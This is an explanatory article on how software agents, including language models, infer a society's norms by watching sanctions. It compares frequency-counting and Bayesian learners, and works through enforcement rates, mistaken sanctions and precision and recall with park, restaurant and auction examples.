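# Learning norms from sanctions when enforcement is rare, mistaken or delayed

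## How can an agent learn a norm by watching who is punished?

Norm identification is the task of inferring a society's norms from what an observer can see. The term comes from research on multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that studies groups of software agents, each pursuing its own goals. Oren and Meneguzzi (2020) point out in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* that other researchers call the same task norm learning, norm recognition or norm detection. The task arises wherever an agent joins a society that its designer did not build, such as a trading site, a game world or a forum where programs post alongside people.

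A newcomer can learn a norm by noting whom the others punish and looking for what the punished agents did. This avoids some of the problems with giving the newcomer a list of rules. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) gives several reasons why a list can fail. Some rules are implicit, so nobody has a list to hand over. The newcomer may not share the residents' vocabulary, a resident may act in bad faith, and the rules may change later.

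### The park

*Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* simulates a park where 100 software agents move around a grid, eating as they go. Forty-six of them litter and 50 never do. The other four don't litter either, and they sometimes punish litterers by yelling or shaking their heads.

Suppose a newcomer sees a visitor eat a sandwich, drop the wrapper and walk on, and then sees somebody yell at that visitor. The newcomer has to work out what the yelling was about.

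Here, a norm is a group's rule that forbids or requires an act and that the group backs with sanctions. A sanction is a visible negative reaction to an agent, such as a rebuke, a fine or exclusion. A norm that forbids an act, such as littering, is a prohibition. A norm that requires an act, such as cleaning up after one's dog, is an obligation. When a newcomer sees an agent rebuked for breaking a prohibition, the newcomer can search the agent's recent acts for the cause. When the agent has broken an obligation, the cause is something it failed to do, which leaves the newcomer with a very large number of possibilities.

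A candidate norm is a rule the learner is considering but has not yet accepted. Seeing someone rebuked after they eat and then litter suggests several: no eating, no littering, or no littering straight after a meal.

Sanctions distinguish norms from habits. Suppose most visitors walk clockwise round a pond. If one of them goes the other way and nobody minds, the clockwise walk is only a regularity. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) defines a behaviour as normative when a widely shared, conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages its opposite. The paper counts approval as a sanction too, and stresses the effect of sanctions on third parties. If someone remarks to a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the prime minister never hears it, but the friend learns something about how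 prime ministers should behave.

Telling a norm from a habit is harder in practice than the definition suggests. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a newcomer language model among resident models that were discussing exam questions. The residents shared their reasoning only with agents whose messages followed a hidden style rule, and otherwise answered "No response." In one case the rule required a certain symbol. The residents also habitually used a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish", though nobody enforced these. The newcomer summarised the rule as requiring all four features. Such copying persisted even when the researchers explicitly penalised it.

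Learning went better in a second experiment. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a newcomer into simulated cafés and shops where the residents live under an arbitrary rule and a red cross marks any agent that breaks it. The researchers took the eight norms that one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already solved perfectly and gave all the residents an extra, unenforced habit. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm. The model found these norms easy, so this result does not overturn the first experiment's. The form of the sanction may also matter, since a red cross marks a single move, whereas a refusal to answer rejects a whole message and leaves the newcomer to guess which part was objectionable.

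### What the learner takes for granted

Researchers who build agents that learn from sanctions usually assume that sanctions are visible. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) go furthest by giving every agent access to a record of all sanctions, which they compare to gossip or a shared database. The park agents see only what happens in their own society. In real life, though, people often sanction by silence, avoidance or exclusion, as Wynn and colleagues note, and an onlooker may see nothing.

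Another assumption is that the learner can recognise a sanction before it knows any of the norms. In an example from Cranefield and colleagues, a passer-by who sees a police officer hand someone a notice understands that the officer has detected a violation, without knowing which one. The park agents are given a filter that identifies yells and head-shakes as sanctions, though the study concedes that identifying sanctions is itself a difficult problem. For example, drivers honk to admonish one another but also to warn of danger, and Vinitsky and colleagues accept that people can disagree about which a given honk was. Their model avoids the difficulty by stipulating that all agents know which events are sanctions.

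Finally, a sanction does not identify the rule that was broken. Cranefield and colleagues represent every sanction by the same symbol, whatever provoked it. This assumption rightly makes the learner's task harder, because a learner who was told the rule with each sanction would only have to follow instructions.

### Missing, mistaken and delayed sanctions

None of this requires enforcement to be reliable, and it rarely is.

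A sanction is missing when a visitor drops a wrapper behind the fountain and nobody reacts, perhaps because no punisher saw it or because one saw it and let it pass. In a later run of the park simulation, with 50 agents spread over four societies, agents that objected to littering punished 25% of littering, while others that objected to eating punished only 5% of eating. Missing sanctions hinder some learners more than others. Vinitsky and colleagues treat every unused opportunity to punish as approval, so if someone was in a position to object, the dropped wrapper counts as weak evidence that littering is fine.

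A mistaken sanction falls on an agent that did not break the norm. For example, a park visitor may yell at another for eating an apple, either out of spite or out of sincere personal disapproval, when the park has no rule against it. Cranefield and colleagues allow for both motives, set the chance of such a punishment at 1% per step, and assume that an observer cannot tell it from a genuine sanction. The rate could be much higher where agents gain by accusing each other. In two of the three simulated settings in Ye and Steinhardt's *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), false reports led to the removal of compliant agents nearly as fast as violators.

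Suppose a warden fines a visitor for dropping a wrapper two days earlier, and the visitor is feeding the ducks when the fine arrives. An onlooker would see the littering go unpunished and the duck-feeding punished, so a single delayed fine looks like one missing sanction and one mistaken one. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* acknowledges that its method would fail for a speeding ticket that arrives after two days, because the agents may not remember events that far back, but argues that most social norms have immediate sanctions. That is plausible for yelling, but less so for fines or for the example in Vinitsky and colleagues of a customer who leaves a one-star review several days after visiting a restaurant.

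### Deserved and undeserved sanctions in 1,000 acts

Four rates describe how much a newcomer can expect to learn from the sanctions it sees:

- r, the enforcement rate, is the probability that another agent notices a violation and sanctions it.
- e, the mistaken-sanction rate, is the probability that a sanction falls on an act for reasons other than a violation of the norm.
- s, the signal rate, is the probability that any sanction at all follows a violation.
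- v, the violation rate, is the share of observed acts that break the norm.

The enforcement rate, r, is the chance that somebody sees the violation multiplied by the chance that the witness does something about it. Cranefield and colleagues set both at 0.99 in their experiments, which gives an r of about 0.98.

A violation goes unsanctioned only if enforcement misses it, which has probability 1 − r, and no mistaken sanction hits it, which has probability 1 − e. The signal rate is therefore s = 1 − (1 − e)(1 − r), or s = e + (1 − e)r.

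Take r = 25%, the rate for littering in the park simulation, and e = 1%, the rate in the Bayesian model. Then s = 25.75%. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that 5% of the acts in the park are littering. Over 1,000 acts the newcomer can expect to see the following, leaving delay aside:

| | Acts | Sanctioned | Not sanctioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Littering | 50 | 12.9 | 37.1 |
| Everything else | 950 | 9.5 | 940.5 |
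| Total | 1,000 | 22.4 | 977.6 |

About 42% of the sanctions fall on agents that did not litter, even though a compliant act has only a 1% chance of drawing one. This happens because there are 950 compliant acts and only 50 acts of littering. Nearly three in four litterers go unpunished.

Sanctions still carry information about the norm, because littering draws one 25.75% of the time and other acts 1% of the time, a ratio of roughly 26 to 1. Learners that count sanctions and learners that use Bayes' rule both depend on this gap but handle it differently.

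The balance between deserved and undeserved sanctions is sensitive to v. If only 1% of acts are littering, the same 1,000 acts yield 2.6 deserved sanctions and 9.9 undeserved ones. The newcomer has less to learn from because visitors litter less, even though enforcement is no worse. Oren and Meneguzzi consider learning from violations difficult, if not impossible, where agents largely comply. If nobody is rebuked, the newcomer cannot tell from sanctions alone whether the park has no norm against littering or everybody obeys it.

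Some experiments remove these faults. In Li and colleagues' test, r is 1, e is 0 and every sanction is immediate. Even so, the best of the seven language models they tried, Claude Opus 5, completed its task without a violation in only 55.3% of episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0%, and in 90.7% once the researchers told it the norm, so its main trouble was finding the rule rather than obeying it. The models' beliefs improved more after their own violations than after those of others, so even under ideal enforcement they learned rather badly from watching who was punished. Li and colleagues leave noisy feedback to future work.

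### Whether a norm exists and whether breaking it pays

A sanction is both evidence that a norm exists and a reason to comply. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, separate these two roles. The distinction matters because the two can lead to different results.

In the park study, an agent can gain by littering even if it knows that a norm forbids it. A litterer gains 1 point for littering and loses 1 point if another agent punishes it. In a park of 100 agents, each piece of litter also takes 0.01 points from every agent. With the rates above, littering raises the risk of a sanction from 1% to 25.75%, which lowers the litterer's score by 0.2475 points on average. The litterer comes out about 0.74 points ahead, and would end up worse off only if the penalty exceeded 4 points. Conversely, stepping into the pond leaves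 an agent no better off, although no norm forbids it.

An agent can respond to sanctions without inferring a norm. In one experiment in the park study, agents chose between a society with punishers and one without, and they tracked only their own satisfaction. The litterers gradually moved to the society without punishers, and by about step 350 all the non-litterers had gathered in the society with punishers. When agents could also infer norms, the two groups separated about 100 steps sooner.

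Knowing the rule should also help an agent in a new place. Li and colleagues trained simple reinforcement learners, programs that adjust their behaviour by trial and error to raise a score, for a million steps on each norm. The better of their two versions succeeded in 12.7% of episodes on the familiar floor plan and 2.0% on an unfamiliar one. Claude Opus 5, which carried over a belief about the norm in words, dropped only from 55.3% to 51.3%. This is weak evidence that knowing the rule helps, because the two kinds of system differ in many other ways.

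Weak enforcement also affects the two questions differently. If r fell to 5%, the rate at which the park's other punishers objected to eating, a sanction would have to take away 20 points to make littering a losing choice. But littering would still draw sanctions about six times as often as other acts, so a newcomer who watched for long enough could learn the norm even after it had stopped deterring anyone who cared only about points.

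## How do learners that count sanctions decide that a norm exists?

One way to find a norm is to compare how often different acts draw a sanction, as in the ratio of 26 to 1 for littering. The park agents use a simpler method: after each sanction, they look back at what the punished agent had just been doing and count how often each act appears. Acts that recur become candidate norms, and the learner keeps a candidate only if it appears often enough to reach a level of support called the identification threshold.

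### From a sanction to a list of suspects

The procedure in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* has four steps:

1. The observer records every act it sees, with the time and the agents involved, and remembers the last 20 time steps.
2. Whenever one agent sanctions another, the observer cuts out the last few acts of the punished agent. These acts form an episode. Their number is the window size, which is three in the park.
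3. The observer scores each act, and each unbroken run of acts, by the share of episodes in which it appears.
4. It keeps every act or run whose score reaches the threshold.

If a visitor eats a sandwich, drops the wrapper and walks on before somebody yells, the observer records the episode as "eat, litter, move" and ignores what the yeller had been doing.

In the third step, the number of possible runs grows quickly with the number of acts. Three possible acts and a window of three allow 39 different runs: 3 single acts, 9 pairs and 27 triples. With 24 possible acts, the most the researchers tried, there are 14,424. The observer therefore scores single acts first and discards those below the threshold. It builds pairs only from the remaining acts, and triples only from the remaining pairs. This doesn't discard any run that would have met the threshold, because a pair can't appear in more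 episodes than either of its acts.

The researchers adapted the search from WINEPI, a data-mining algorithm that finds frequent sequences of events. They changed it to allow repeated events, such as littering twice in a row, since a society might tolerate the first instance and punish the second.

### Ten episodes at three thresholds

In the paper's example, the observer has seen ten sanctions. Three followed the sequence eat-litter-eat, two followed eat-litter-move, two followed litter-eat-litter, two followed move-eat-litter, and one followed eat-eat-litter.

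Eating and littering each appear in all ten episodes, so both score 100%. Moving appears in four, so it scores 40%. Among the pairs, "eating, then littering" scores 100% and "littering, then eating" scores 50%. The table shows everything that meets at least one of the three thresholds.

| Act or run | Score | Threshold 25% | Threshold 50% | Threshold 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 100% | kept | kept | kept |
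| Litter | 100% | kept | kept | kept |
| Eat, litter | 100% | kept | kept | kept |
| Litter, eat | 50% | kept | kept | dropped |
| Move | 40% | kept | dropped | dropped |
| Eat, litter, eat | 30% | kept | dropped | dropped |
| Candidates | | 6 | 4 | 3 |

(The paper's formula for the score divides by the total number of events instead of the number of episodes. That would give eating 14 out of 30, or 47%, and no candidate would pass at 50%. The worked figures are all shares of episodes, so the formula is probably a slip.)

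Raising the threshold eliminates the norm against moving and some candidates that arise from the chance order of actions, but it never shows whether the sanction is for eating or littering. Even at 100%, the observer has the same three candidates as after a single yell: no eating, no littering, and no littering immediately after eating. To choose between them, it has to ask another agent, which is called verification.

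The same thing happened in the simulated park. For one agent, a threshold of 25% gave seven candidates, 50% gave five and 100% gave three. The three at 100% were again eating, littering, and eating followed by littering. All the scores in that run were multiples of 25%, and they match what the agent would get from four sanctions, three after one sequence (litter, eat, litter) and one after another (eat, eat, litter). If the agent observed those sanctions, the 25% threshold excluded nothing, because anything that happens in one of four episodes scores 25%.

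### What the threshold measures

This kind of data mining developed from questions such as what share of people who buy diapers also buy beer. The direction of the question matters because most diaper buyers might buy beer even if hardly any beer buyers buy diapers.

The park agents calculate the share of sanctions that came shortly after littering. In *Internal agent architecture for norm identification*, which describes an earlier version of the algorithm, Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues explicitly define the score as the probability of the act given that a sanction has occurred. The enforcement rate, r, is instead the probability of a sanction given that a violation has occurred. In the earlier example of 1,000 acts, r was 25%, but a learner that looked only at the act just before each sanction would give littering a score of about 58%, the share of sanctions that followed it.

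If nobody is ever punished by mistake, the score does not depend on r. Suppose the park's punishers yell at half of all litterers at first, and later at only one in twenty. The observer sees a tenth as many sanctions, but littering still comes before every one of them, so it still scores 100%. If some sanctions are mistaken, the score does depend on r, because mistaken sanctions make up a larger share of the total when deserved sanctions are few. A given threshold implies a minimum enforcement rate only in this second case.

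*Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* draws this distinction in a suggestion for future work, in which an agent recommends norms to a human and reports two figures for each. For example, the agent might report that littering was involved in 100% of sanctions and that punishers sanctioned 50% of littering. The paper's algorithm uses only the first figure.

This explains why harmless eating scores as high as littering. In the park, an agent litters only after it has eaten, so every yell at a litterer also follows a meal. The observer has also recorded the meals to which nobody objected, which are evidence that eating is not what gets punished, but the algorithm ignores them because it only examines the record where it finds a sanction. In the earlier version's simulation, half the agents never littered and the others did so after about half their meals, so roughly three meals in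 four led to no litter and gave a punisher no reason to yell. A learner that checked how often eating led to a sanction would have found it about a quarter as risky as littering.

The earlier version partly avoided this problem. It counted a single act only if that act came immediately before the sanction. On the same ten episodes, eating then scores 30% and littering 50%, so at a threshold of 50% a general ban on eating is no longer on the list. But this works only if the punisher reacts at once. If every litterer took one step before the yell came, moving would score 100% and littering, taken alone, would score 0%. The later version accepts an act anywhere in the window, so it handles short delays better but is less able to rule out acts that were not being punished, such as eating.

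That earlier simulation doesn't show that a counting learner copes with very weak enforcement, because its enforcement was a good deal stronger than it first appears. Five punishers watched a park of 100 agents, and each punished the littering it saw with a probability of 6%. But each could react either in the step when the littering happened or in the next one, so if the chances were independent, the five together would catch about 46% of littering. After 100 steps, with the threshold at 45%, the two candidates were "littering" and "eating followed by littering".

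A score that is a share of all sanctions also has the drawback of depending on what else the society punishes. When the researchers added punishers who objected to eating, they set the threshold at 25%. Agents ate at least twice as often as they littered, so sanctions for eating would have outnumbered those for littering. In a society with ten norms that agents broke equally often and punishers always enforced, each kind of violation would account for only about a tenth of the sanctions. A learner with a threshold of 50% could then miss all ten norms.

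### Finding an act that did not happen

When a waiter yells at a customer for not tipping, the sanction is for an omission. To notice the omission, an observer has to know what other customers do in the same position, so the obligation algorithm also uses episodes that ended without a sanction.

Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, in *A data mining approach to identify obligation norms in agent societies*, illustrate this with an auction house where winning bidders are supposed to pay. The observer has ten episodes, and a sanction occurs in three of them. It proceeds as follows:

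1. It looks for whatever the sanctioned episodes have in common. With a threshold of 100% it keeps bidding, winning, and bidding followed by winning.
2. It searches the seven unsanctioned episodes for the same pattern. Six of them contain a bid followed by a win.
3. It looks for longer sequences in those six that include the bid and the win plus something else. In five of the six, the buyer pays after winning, so bid, win, pay scores 83%.
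4. It keeps the longer sequences that reach a further threshold. At 50% there are four, and the one with payment has the highest score.

The extra act in each surviving sequence is the suspected obligation. Here the observer would first ask a neighbour whether buyers must pay after winning, which is a real obligation. The other three candidates each score 50% and involve receiving goods. In one of them, the buyer receives something before the bid. These three are on the list only because deliveries are common in an auction house.

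This version also tested whether enough of the unsanctioned episodes contained the pattern at all, which made three thresholds. The researchers later dropped that test and kept two thresholds, one for the sanctioned episodes and one for the unsanctioned episodes that resemble them. They tried the simplified algorithm in a simulated restaurant with 25 customers who tipped, 21 who didn't, and 4 waiters who punished some of those who didn't. The number of candidates depended heavily on the settings:

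| | Unsanctioned episodes: 100% | Unsanctioned episodes: 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctioned episodes: 100% | 9 | 35 |
| Sanctioned episodes: 50% | 37 | 57 |

Relaxing either threshold roughly quadruples the list of candidate norms. The agent may have to ask somebody else about each candidate, so a long list is a burden. Even the strictest setting leaves nine candidates in a restaurant whose waiters enforce a single norm. One reason is that the same obligation can appear in several forms. "Tip between paying and leaving" and "tip between paying and leaving, having eaten" are separate candidates, and they score the same if every tipper has eaten.

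The two thresholds also react differently to missing sanctions. The threshold for sanctioned episodes behaves like the one for prohibitions. If waiters ignore most offenders, the observer has fewer sanctioned episodes to work with, but those episodes still have the same things in common. Missing sanctions affect the threshold for unsanctioned episodes more, because the algorithm treats a customer who leaves without tipping and isn't sanctioned as an example of acceptable behaviour.

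Suppose each of the 46 customers visits once. If the waiters punish every customer who fails to tip, only the 25 who tip go unsanctioned, so tipping scores 100%. If the waiters punish only a quarter of the 21 who don't tip, about 16 of them also go unsanctioned, and the score falls to 25 out of 41, or 61%. An unpunished violation therefore counts against the norm in the search for obligations, although it has no effect on the search for prohibitions.

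### A threshold that moves

No single threshold suits every society, so the park agents can adjust theirs. Each agent starts with a threshold of 50%. It raises the threshold by 5 percentage points when a search leaves its norms unchanged and lowers it by 5 points when a search finds no norm. It resets the threshold to 50% when it enters a new society.

The agent raises the threshold to save work. If a threshold of 100% finds the same norms as one of 50%, the agent doesn't need to generate and check the weaker candidates. It lowers the threshold to explore candidates it had previously ruled out.

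In the simulation, an agent that stayed in a single society with one type of punisher gradually reached 100%, while one that travelled between four societies repeatedly fell back to 50%. Another agent found no norm between steps 80 and 111, and its threshold fell during that time, then recovered once it found one. The first agent reached 100% largely because the park's punishers yelled only at agents that had done what they objected to, so every sanction followed a real violation.

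Scarce sanctions are a harder case, and lowering the threshold seems to address the wrong problem. If the agent's 20-step memory contains no sanctions, the agent has no episodes to score. It finds no norm and lowers its threshold, but no threshold is low enough to find a pattern in an empty list. At one search every five steps, the threshold would fall from 50% to zero in 50 steps.

After the first sanction (a yell), the agent has only one episode in memory, so everything in it scores 100%. If the episode is eat, litter, move, the agent gets six candidate norms: three acts, two pairs and the triple. It would get the same six with the threshold at its maximum. The score is a share and does not depend on the number of sanctions, so one out of one counts as much as fifty out of fifty. Raising the threshold therefore does not prevent the agent from drawing a conclusion from a single sanction,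 including a mistaken one.

The lowered threshold becomes harmful after a few more sanctions. With four episodes in memory, an agent whose threshold has fallen to 25% keeps every act and every sequence of acts it has seen before a sanction, even if the link is a coincidence. It then has to ask its neighbours about them, and in a park with little enforcement they may know no more than it does.

Lowering the threshold makes sense when sanctions are plentiful but have mixed causes. If the park enforces two norms, or if some of the yelling is spiteful, each real norm will score below 100% and a stricter learner will miss it. But the agent reacts only to having found no norm, whether it has seen fifty confusing sanctions or none. When sanctions are scarce, it would probably do better to keep its threshold and extend its memory, or to wait until it has seen a minimum number of sanctions. Savarimuthu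 and colleagues mention waiting in a footnote to the earlier version, but their simulation doesn't test it.

Raising the threshold can also lead the agent to delete a norm that is still in force. Once the threshold is at 100%, a single yell at somebody who hasn't littered can push the norm against littering below it. If the agent remembers five sanctions and one of them is mistaken, littering scores 80%, and the agent needs four failed searches to lower its threshold that far. At one search every five steps, this takes 20 steps. By then the mistaken sanction has dropped out of the agent's memory, but the agent may already have deleted the norm.

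### A threshold on compliance

Other learners apply a threshold to compliance rather than to sanctions. One example is EMIL-A, an agent architecture produced by EMIL, a European research project on how norms emerge. *How Social Norms Can Make the World More Regular and Better* (Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte, 2013) says that an EMIL-A agent begins to suspect a norm when somebody states one, either with a word such as "must" or as a judgement, for instance that it is impolite not to answer when asked. The agent holds this as a candidate and watches how others behave. If the share of the population that it sees complying passes a threshold, the agent comes to believe that the norm exists. If it sees no further instance of the behaviour within a fixed time, it forgets the candidate.

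An EMIL-A agent can learn a norm that everybody obeys, which an agent that counts sanctions cannot do because there are no sanctions to count. But the EMIL-A agent needs somebody to state the rule, and it struggles with norms that many people break. In the park, 54 of the 100 agents refrain from littering, and in the restaurant, 25 of the 46 customers (also 54%) tip. With a threshold of 60%, it would reject both norms, no matter how often it saw offenders punished. An agent that counts sanctions could learn the norm against littering from a few yells if it could rule out eating as the reason for them.

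It is hard to say which threshold works better in practice. Cecconi and colleagues tested a simplified EMIL-A in a world where agents coloured the cells of a grid red, black or grey and sometimes told one another which colour to use. They measured the final mix of colours but didn't report how often the agents recognised a norm correctly.

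## How can a learner allow for sanctions it knows to be unreliable?

A newcomer may know that the punishers in a park miss most of the littering, or that some of them yell out of spite. A learner that only counts sanctions has no way to use this knowledge, but one that uses Bayes' rule does. The rule revises a belief by comparing how probable an observation would be if the belief were true with how probable it would be if the belief were false. A yell at a litterer is fairly probable where a norm against littering exists and improbable where none does, and the gap between those probabilities depends on how reliable the punishers are.

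The learner that Cranefield and colleagues proposed in 2016 works this way. It also learns without sanctions, from which routes to a goal other agents take and which they avoid.

### Norms as rules about routes

The model represents the world as a graph, in which each node is a state and each link is an action that leads from one state to another. An agent's goal consists of a start node and a destination, and its plan is a sequence of nodes from one to the other. The observer sees the routes that others take and the steps at which somebody sanctioned them, but not the reasons.

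Norms in this world restrict routes, and there are six types. If the nodes are places in a park, they could look like this:

| Norm | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| eventually(n) | The route must include n | Every visitor must pass the ticket booth |
| never(n) | The route must not include n | Nobody may enter the rose garden |
| next(m, n) | The node right after m must be n | From the muddy field, go straight to the boot scraper |
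| not next(m, n) | The node right after m must not be n | Don't go straight from the pond to the café |
| eventually(m, n) | After m, the route must include n at some point | Whoever takes a boat must later pass the boathouse |
| never(m, n) | After m, the route must not include n | Whoever has been in the dog run may not enter the playground |

The observer lists every norm that fits one of these patterns and updates its belief in each one separately. In *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021), the list had 1,932 entries for the graph used in the experiments. The list includes obligations as well as prohibitions, so the observer needs no separate procedure for omitted acts. If a norm requires visitors to pass the ticket booth, the observer treats a visitor who never does so as breaking the norm at the last step of the route.

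The learner expresses its belief in a norm as odds against the hypothesis that there are no norms. Odds of 3 mean that the norm is three times as probable as no norm at all. After each observation, the learner updates them:

new odds = old odds × P(observation, if the norm exists) / P(observation, if there is no norm)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Odds suit this problem better than probabilities, which would require a complete list of mutually exclusive hypotheses, but several norms can hold at once, and two can be equivalent. For example, if every route from the gate to the fountain passes the pond or the café, forbidding the pond right after the gate is the same as requiring the café. In the experiments, every norm started with odds of 0.5, but the exact value mattered little because the learner used only the ranking of the norms.

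### The likelihood ratios

In the model, the enforcement rate, r, and the mistaken-sanction rate, e, determine how probable a sanction is at each step:

| | Sanction | No sanction |
|---|---|---|
| The step breaks the candidate norm | e + (1 − e)r | (1 − e)(1 − r) |
| The step does not break it | e | 1 − e |

The top left cell is the signal rate, s. If there are no norms, no step can break one, so the bottom row applies everywhere. Dividing the top row by the bottom row gives the likelihood ratios:

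- A punished violation multiplies the odds of the norm by s/e.
- An unpunished violation multiplies them by (1 − e)(1 − r)/(1 − e), which is 1 − r.
- A step that doesn't break the candidate norm leaves them unchanged, whether or not somebody punishes it.

In the paper r is about 98% and e is 1%. The table keeps e at 1% and adds two lower enforcement rates:

| Enforcement rate | Punished violation | Unpunished violation |
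|---|---|---|
| 98% | odds × 98 | odds ÷ 50 |
| 25% | odds × 25.75 | odds × 0.75 |
| 10% | odds × 10.9 | odds × 0.9 |

If a learner assumes that 98% of violations are punished, one punished and one unpunished violation nearly cancel out as evidence of a norm. If it assumes 10%, one punished violation outweighs about 22 unpunished ones, because a learner that expects most violations to go unpunished learns little when one does. The assumed rate must be roughly right, since a learner that assumed 98% in a society where the rate was 10% would reject real norms.

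The two error rates also prevent any single event from proving or ruling out a norm. If r were exactly 1, one unpunished violation would permanently reduce the odds that the norm exists to zero, and if e were exactly 0, one sanction would prove that it exists.

This arithmetic solves the counting learner's problem with eating and littering. Suppose r is 25% and the newcomer sees ten people eat. Five of them litter, and somebody yells at two of those five as they drop their wrappers. A counting learner with a window of three would give both candidate norms 100%. Under this arithmetic, the odds of a norm against littering rise by a factor of 25.75² × 0.75³, or about 280. The odds of a norm against eating are multiplied by 0.75¹⁰, or about an eighteenth, because ten people ate and nobody objected at the time.

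If everybody who litters has just eaten, the newcomer still can't separate "no littering" from "no littering straight after a meal", because both gain the same factor of 280. But the two rules forbid the same behaviour in that park, so the newcomer can safely obey either. The example also relies on the model's assumption that the yell comes at once.

A step that a norm doesn't cover leaves that norm's odds unchanged, so other norms don't dilute the evidence about it as they do for a counting learner. For example, yelling at somebody for skipping the ticket booth doesn't change the odds of the norm against littering.

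Mistaken sanctions have no effect on that norm either, but they do count as evidence for norms that don't exist. If somebody yells at a visitor for feeding the ducks, the odds of a "no feeding the ducks" norm go up by a factor of 98 under the paper's values. The next time a visitor feeds them and nobody objects, those odds go down by a factor of 50.

### Which routes agents avoid

If everybody walks round a lawn even though the shortest way from the gate to the fountain is across it, a newcomer might suspect a norm without ever seeing a sanction. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* turns this suspicion into a procedure. The observer works out an agent's goal, generates other plans that would achieve it, and notes what the agent could have done but didn't. The basic version assumes that nobody ever violates a norm, so it treats everything an agent does as permitted. One visitor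 crossing the lawn would therefore permanently rule out a real norm.

Cranefield and colleagues replaced this certainty with a probability. They assume that an agent chooses its route as follows:

1. It lists all the routes to its goal.
2. With probability c, the compliance rate, it decides to respect the norm.
3. If it respects the norm, it discards the routes that break it and picks one of the others at random. If not, it picks at random from the whole list.

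They note that real agents need not choose like this; the model only has to give a probability for each route. Suppose there are N routes, K of them comply with the norm, and the observer sees the whole trip. If there is no norm, each route has probability 1/N. If the norm exists, a compliant route has probability c/K + (1 − c)/N and a forbidden one has probability (1 − c)/N. Dividing by 1/N gives the likelihood ratios:

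- A compliant route multiplies the odds of the norm by cN/K + (1 − c).
- A forbidden route multiplies them by 1 − c.

Suppose two of four routes cross the lawn and c is 99%. Each visitor who walks round nearly doubles the odds that a norm forbids crossing, so seven of them raise the odds by a factor of about 124, more than a single punished violation would. One visitor who crosses divides the odds by 100.

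If every route complies with a norm, the ratio is 1 and the observer learns nothing. If no route complies, a law-abiding agent would have given up its goal, so any trip is evidence against the norm.

Unlike sanctions, this evidence can't distinguish a norm from a habit. People may walk round the lawn only because it is wet. The model can allow for such preferences by giving some routes a higher weight, but the experiments weighted all routes equally. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* acknowledges that differences in cost can lead the model to infer norms that don't exist.

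Cranefield and Dhiman tested this kind of evidence without any sanctions. A simulated robot arm moved five blocks into three zones. After it placed a red block in zone 1, it had to put the next block in zone 2, although a square block could also go in zone 3. The observer knew how often the robot ignored the norm. When that rate was 25% or less, the highest-scoring candidate was the real norm or one with the same effect. At higher rates, the "no norm" hypothesis sometimes scored highest. There were only three trials at each rate, but the result suggests that an observer can learn a fairly intricate rule from behaviour alone when the agents it watches have a real choice.

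*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* uses a more graded model of choice. The observer assumes that others know the norms and favour actions with higher long-run value, and that violating a norm lowers that value. A violation with a large benefit therefore surprises the observer less than one with no benefit.

Language models seem to make little use of evidence from other agents' compliance. The models that Li and colleagues tested learned hardly anything from it, and further training did little to change that.

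### When the two kinds of evidence conflict

Suppose a visitor crosses the lawn and somebody yells. The yell suggests that crossing is forbidden, but the crossing itself suggests that it isn't, because people mostly obey norms. The learner multiplies the two ratios. With the paper's values for sanctions, the result depends heavily on the compliance rate:

| Compliance rate | Punished crossing | Unpunished crossing |
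|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98 × 0.01 = 0.98 | odds ÷ 5,000 |
| 70% | 98 × 0.3 = 29 | odds ÷ 170 |

In a society where 99% of agents respect the norms, seeing an act punished barely changes the odds that a norm forbids it, even though punishers catch 98% of violations. If 1% of 1,000 acts are violations, the observer can expect 9.8 deserved sanctions and 9.9 undeserved ones, so a sanction is about as likely to be mistaken as deserved. A learner in such a society has to rely mostly on which routes people avoid.

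### Precision and recall

Cranefield and colleagues tested the learner on a graph with 35 nodes and seven real norms. A simulated agent that knew the norms travelled between nodes and ignored them with a set probability, between 1% and 100%. (The paper's text gives the lowest rate as 0.01%, but its results table lists a probability of 0.01, which is 1%.) An agent that ignores a norm may still comply by chance, so some routes broke no norm even at 100%. The main experiments gave the learner 100 observations and repeated each run 50 times.

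Two measures describe how well the learner would behave afterwards:

- Precision is the share of the routes the learner would take that comply with the real norms.
- Recall is the share of all compliant routes that the learner would be willing to take.

A learner with low precision breaks norms, and one with low recall needlessly avoids allowed actions. Measuring behaviour makes sense here because many different norms lead to the same behaviour.

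The learner adopted a fixed number of the highest-ranked norms, with no identification threshold, even if they were less probable than no norm at all. It would have adopted that many even in a society without norms. In the comparison with other learners, the number was nearly always 18. Only seven norms were real, so at least 11 of the 18 were not, although some of those may have had the same effect as a real one.

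The paper mentions the alternative of adopting only norms with odds above 1. That would be a low bar for sanction evidence. Starting from 0.5, one punished step would raise the odds to 49, and one unpunished repetition would bring them back to just under 1.

With 1% of agents ignoring the norms, precision began at around 55% without sanctions and 60% with them. Both measures improved quickly over the first ten observations and slowly after that. The comparison stopped at 20 observations and included sanctions throughout. It gave these results for the Bayesian learner:

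| Agents ignoring norms | Precision after 1 | Precision after 20 | Recall after 1 | Recall after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 65% | 43% | 96% |
| 30% | 40% | 67% | 31% | 85% |
| 60% | 58% | 62% | 35% | 81% |
| 100% | 35% | 57% | 23% | 74% |

At the lowest rate, recall more than doubled but precision hardly changed. The learner learned more about what was allowed but got little better at avoiding what was forbidden.

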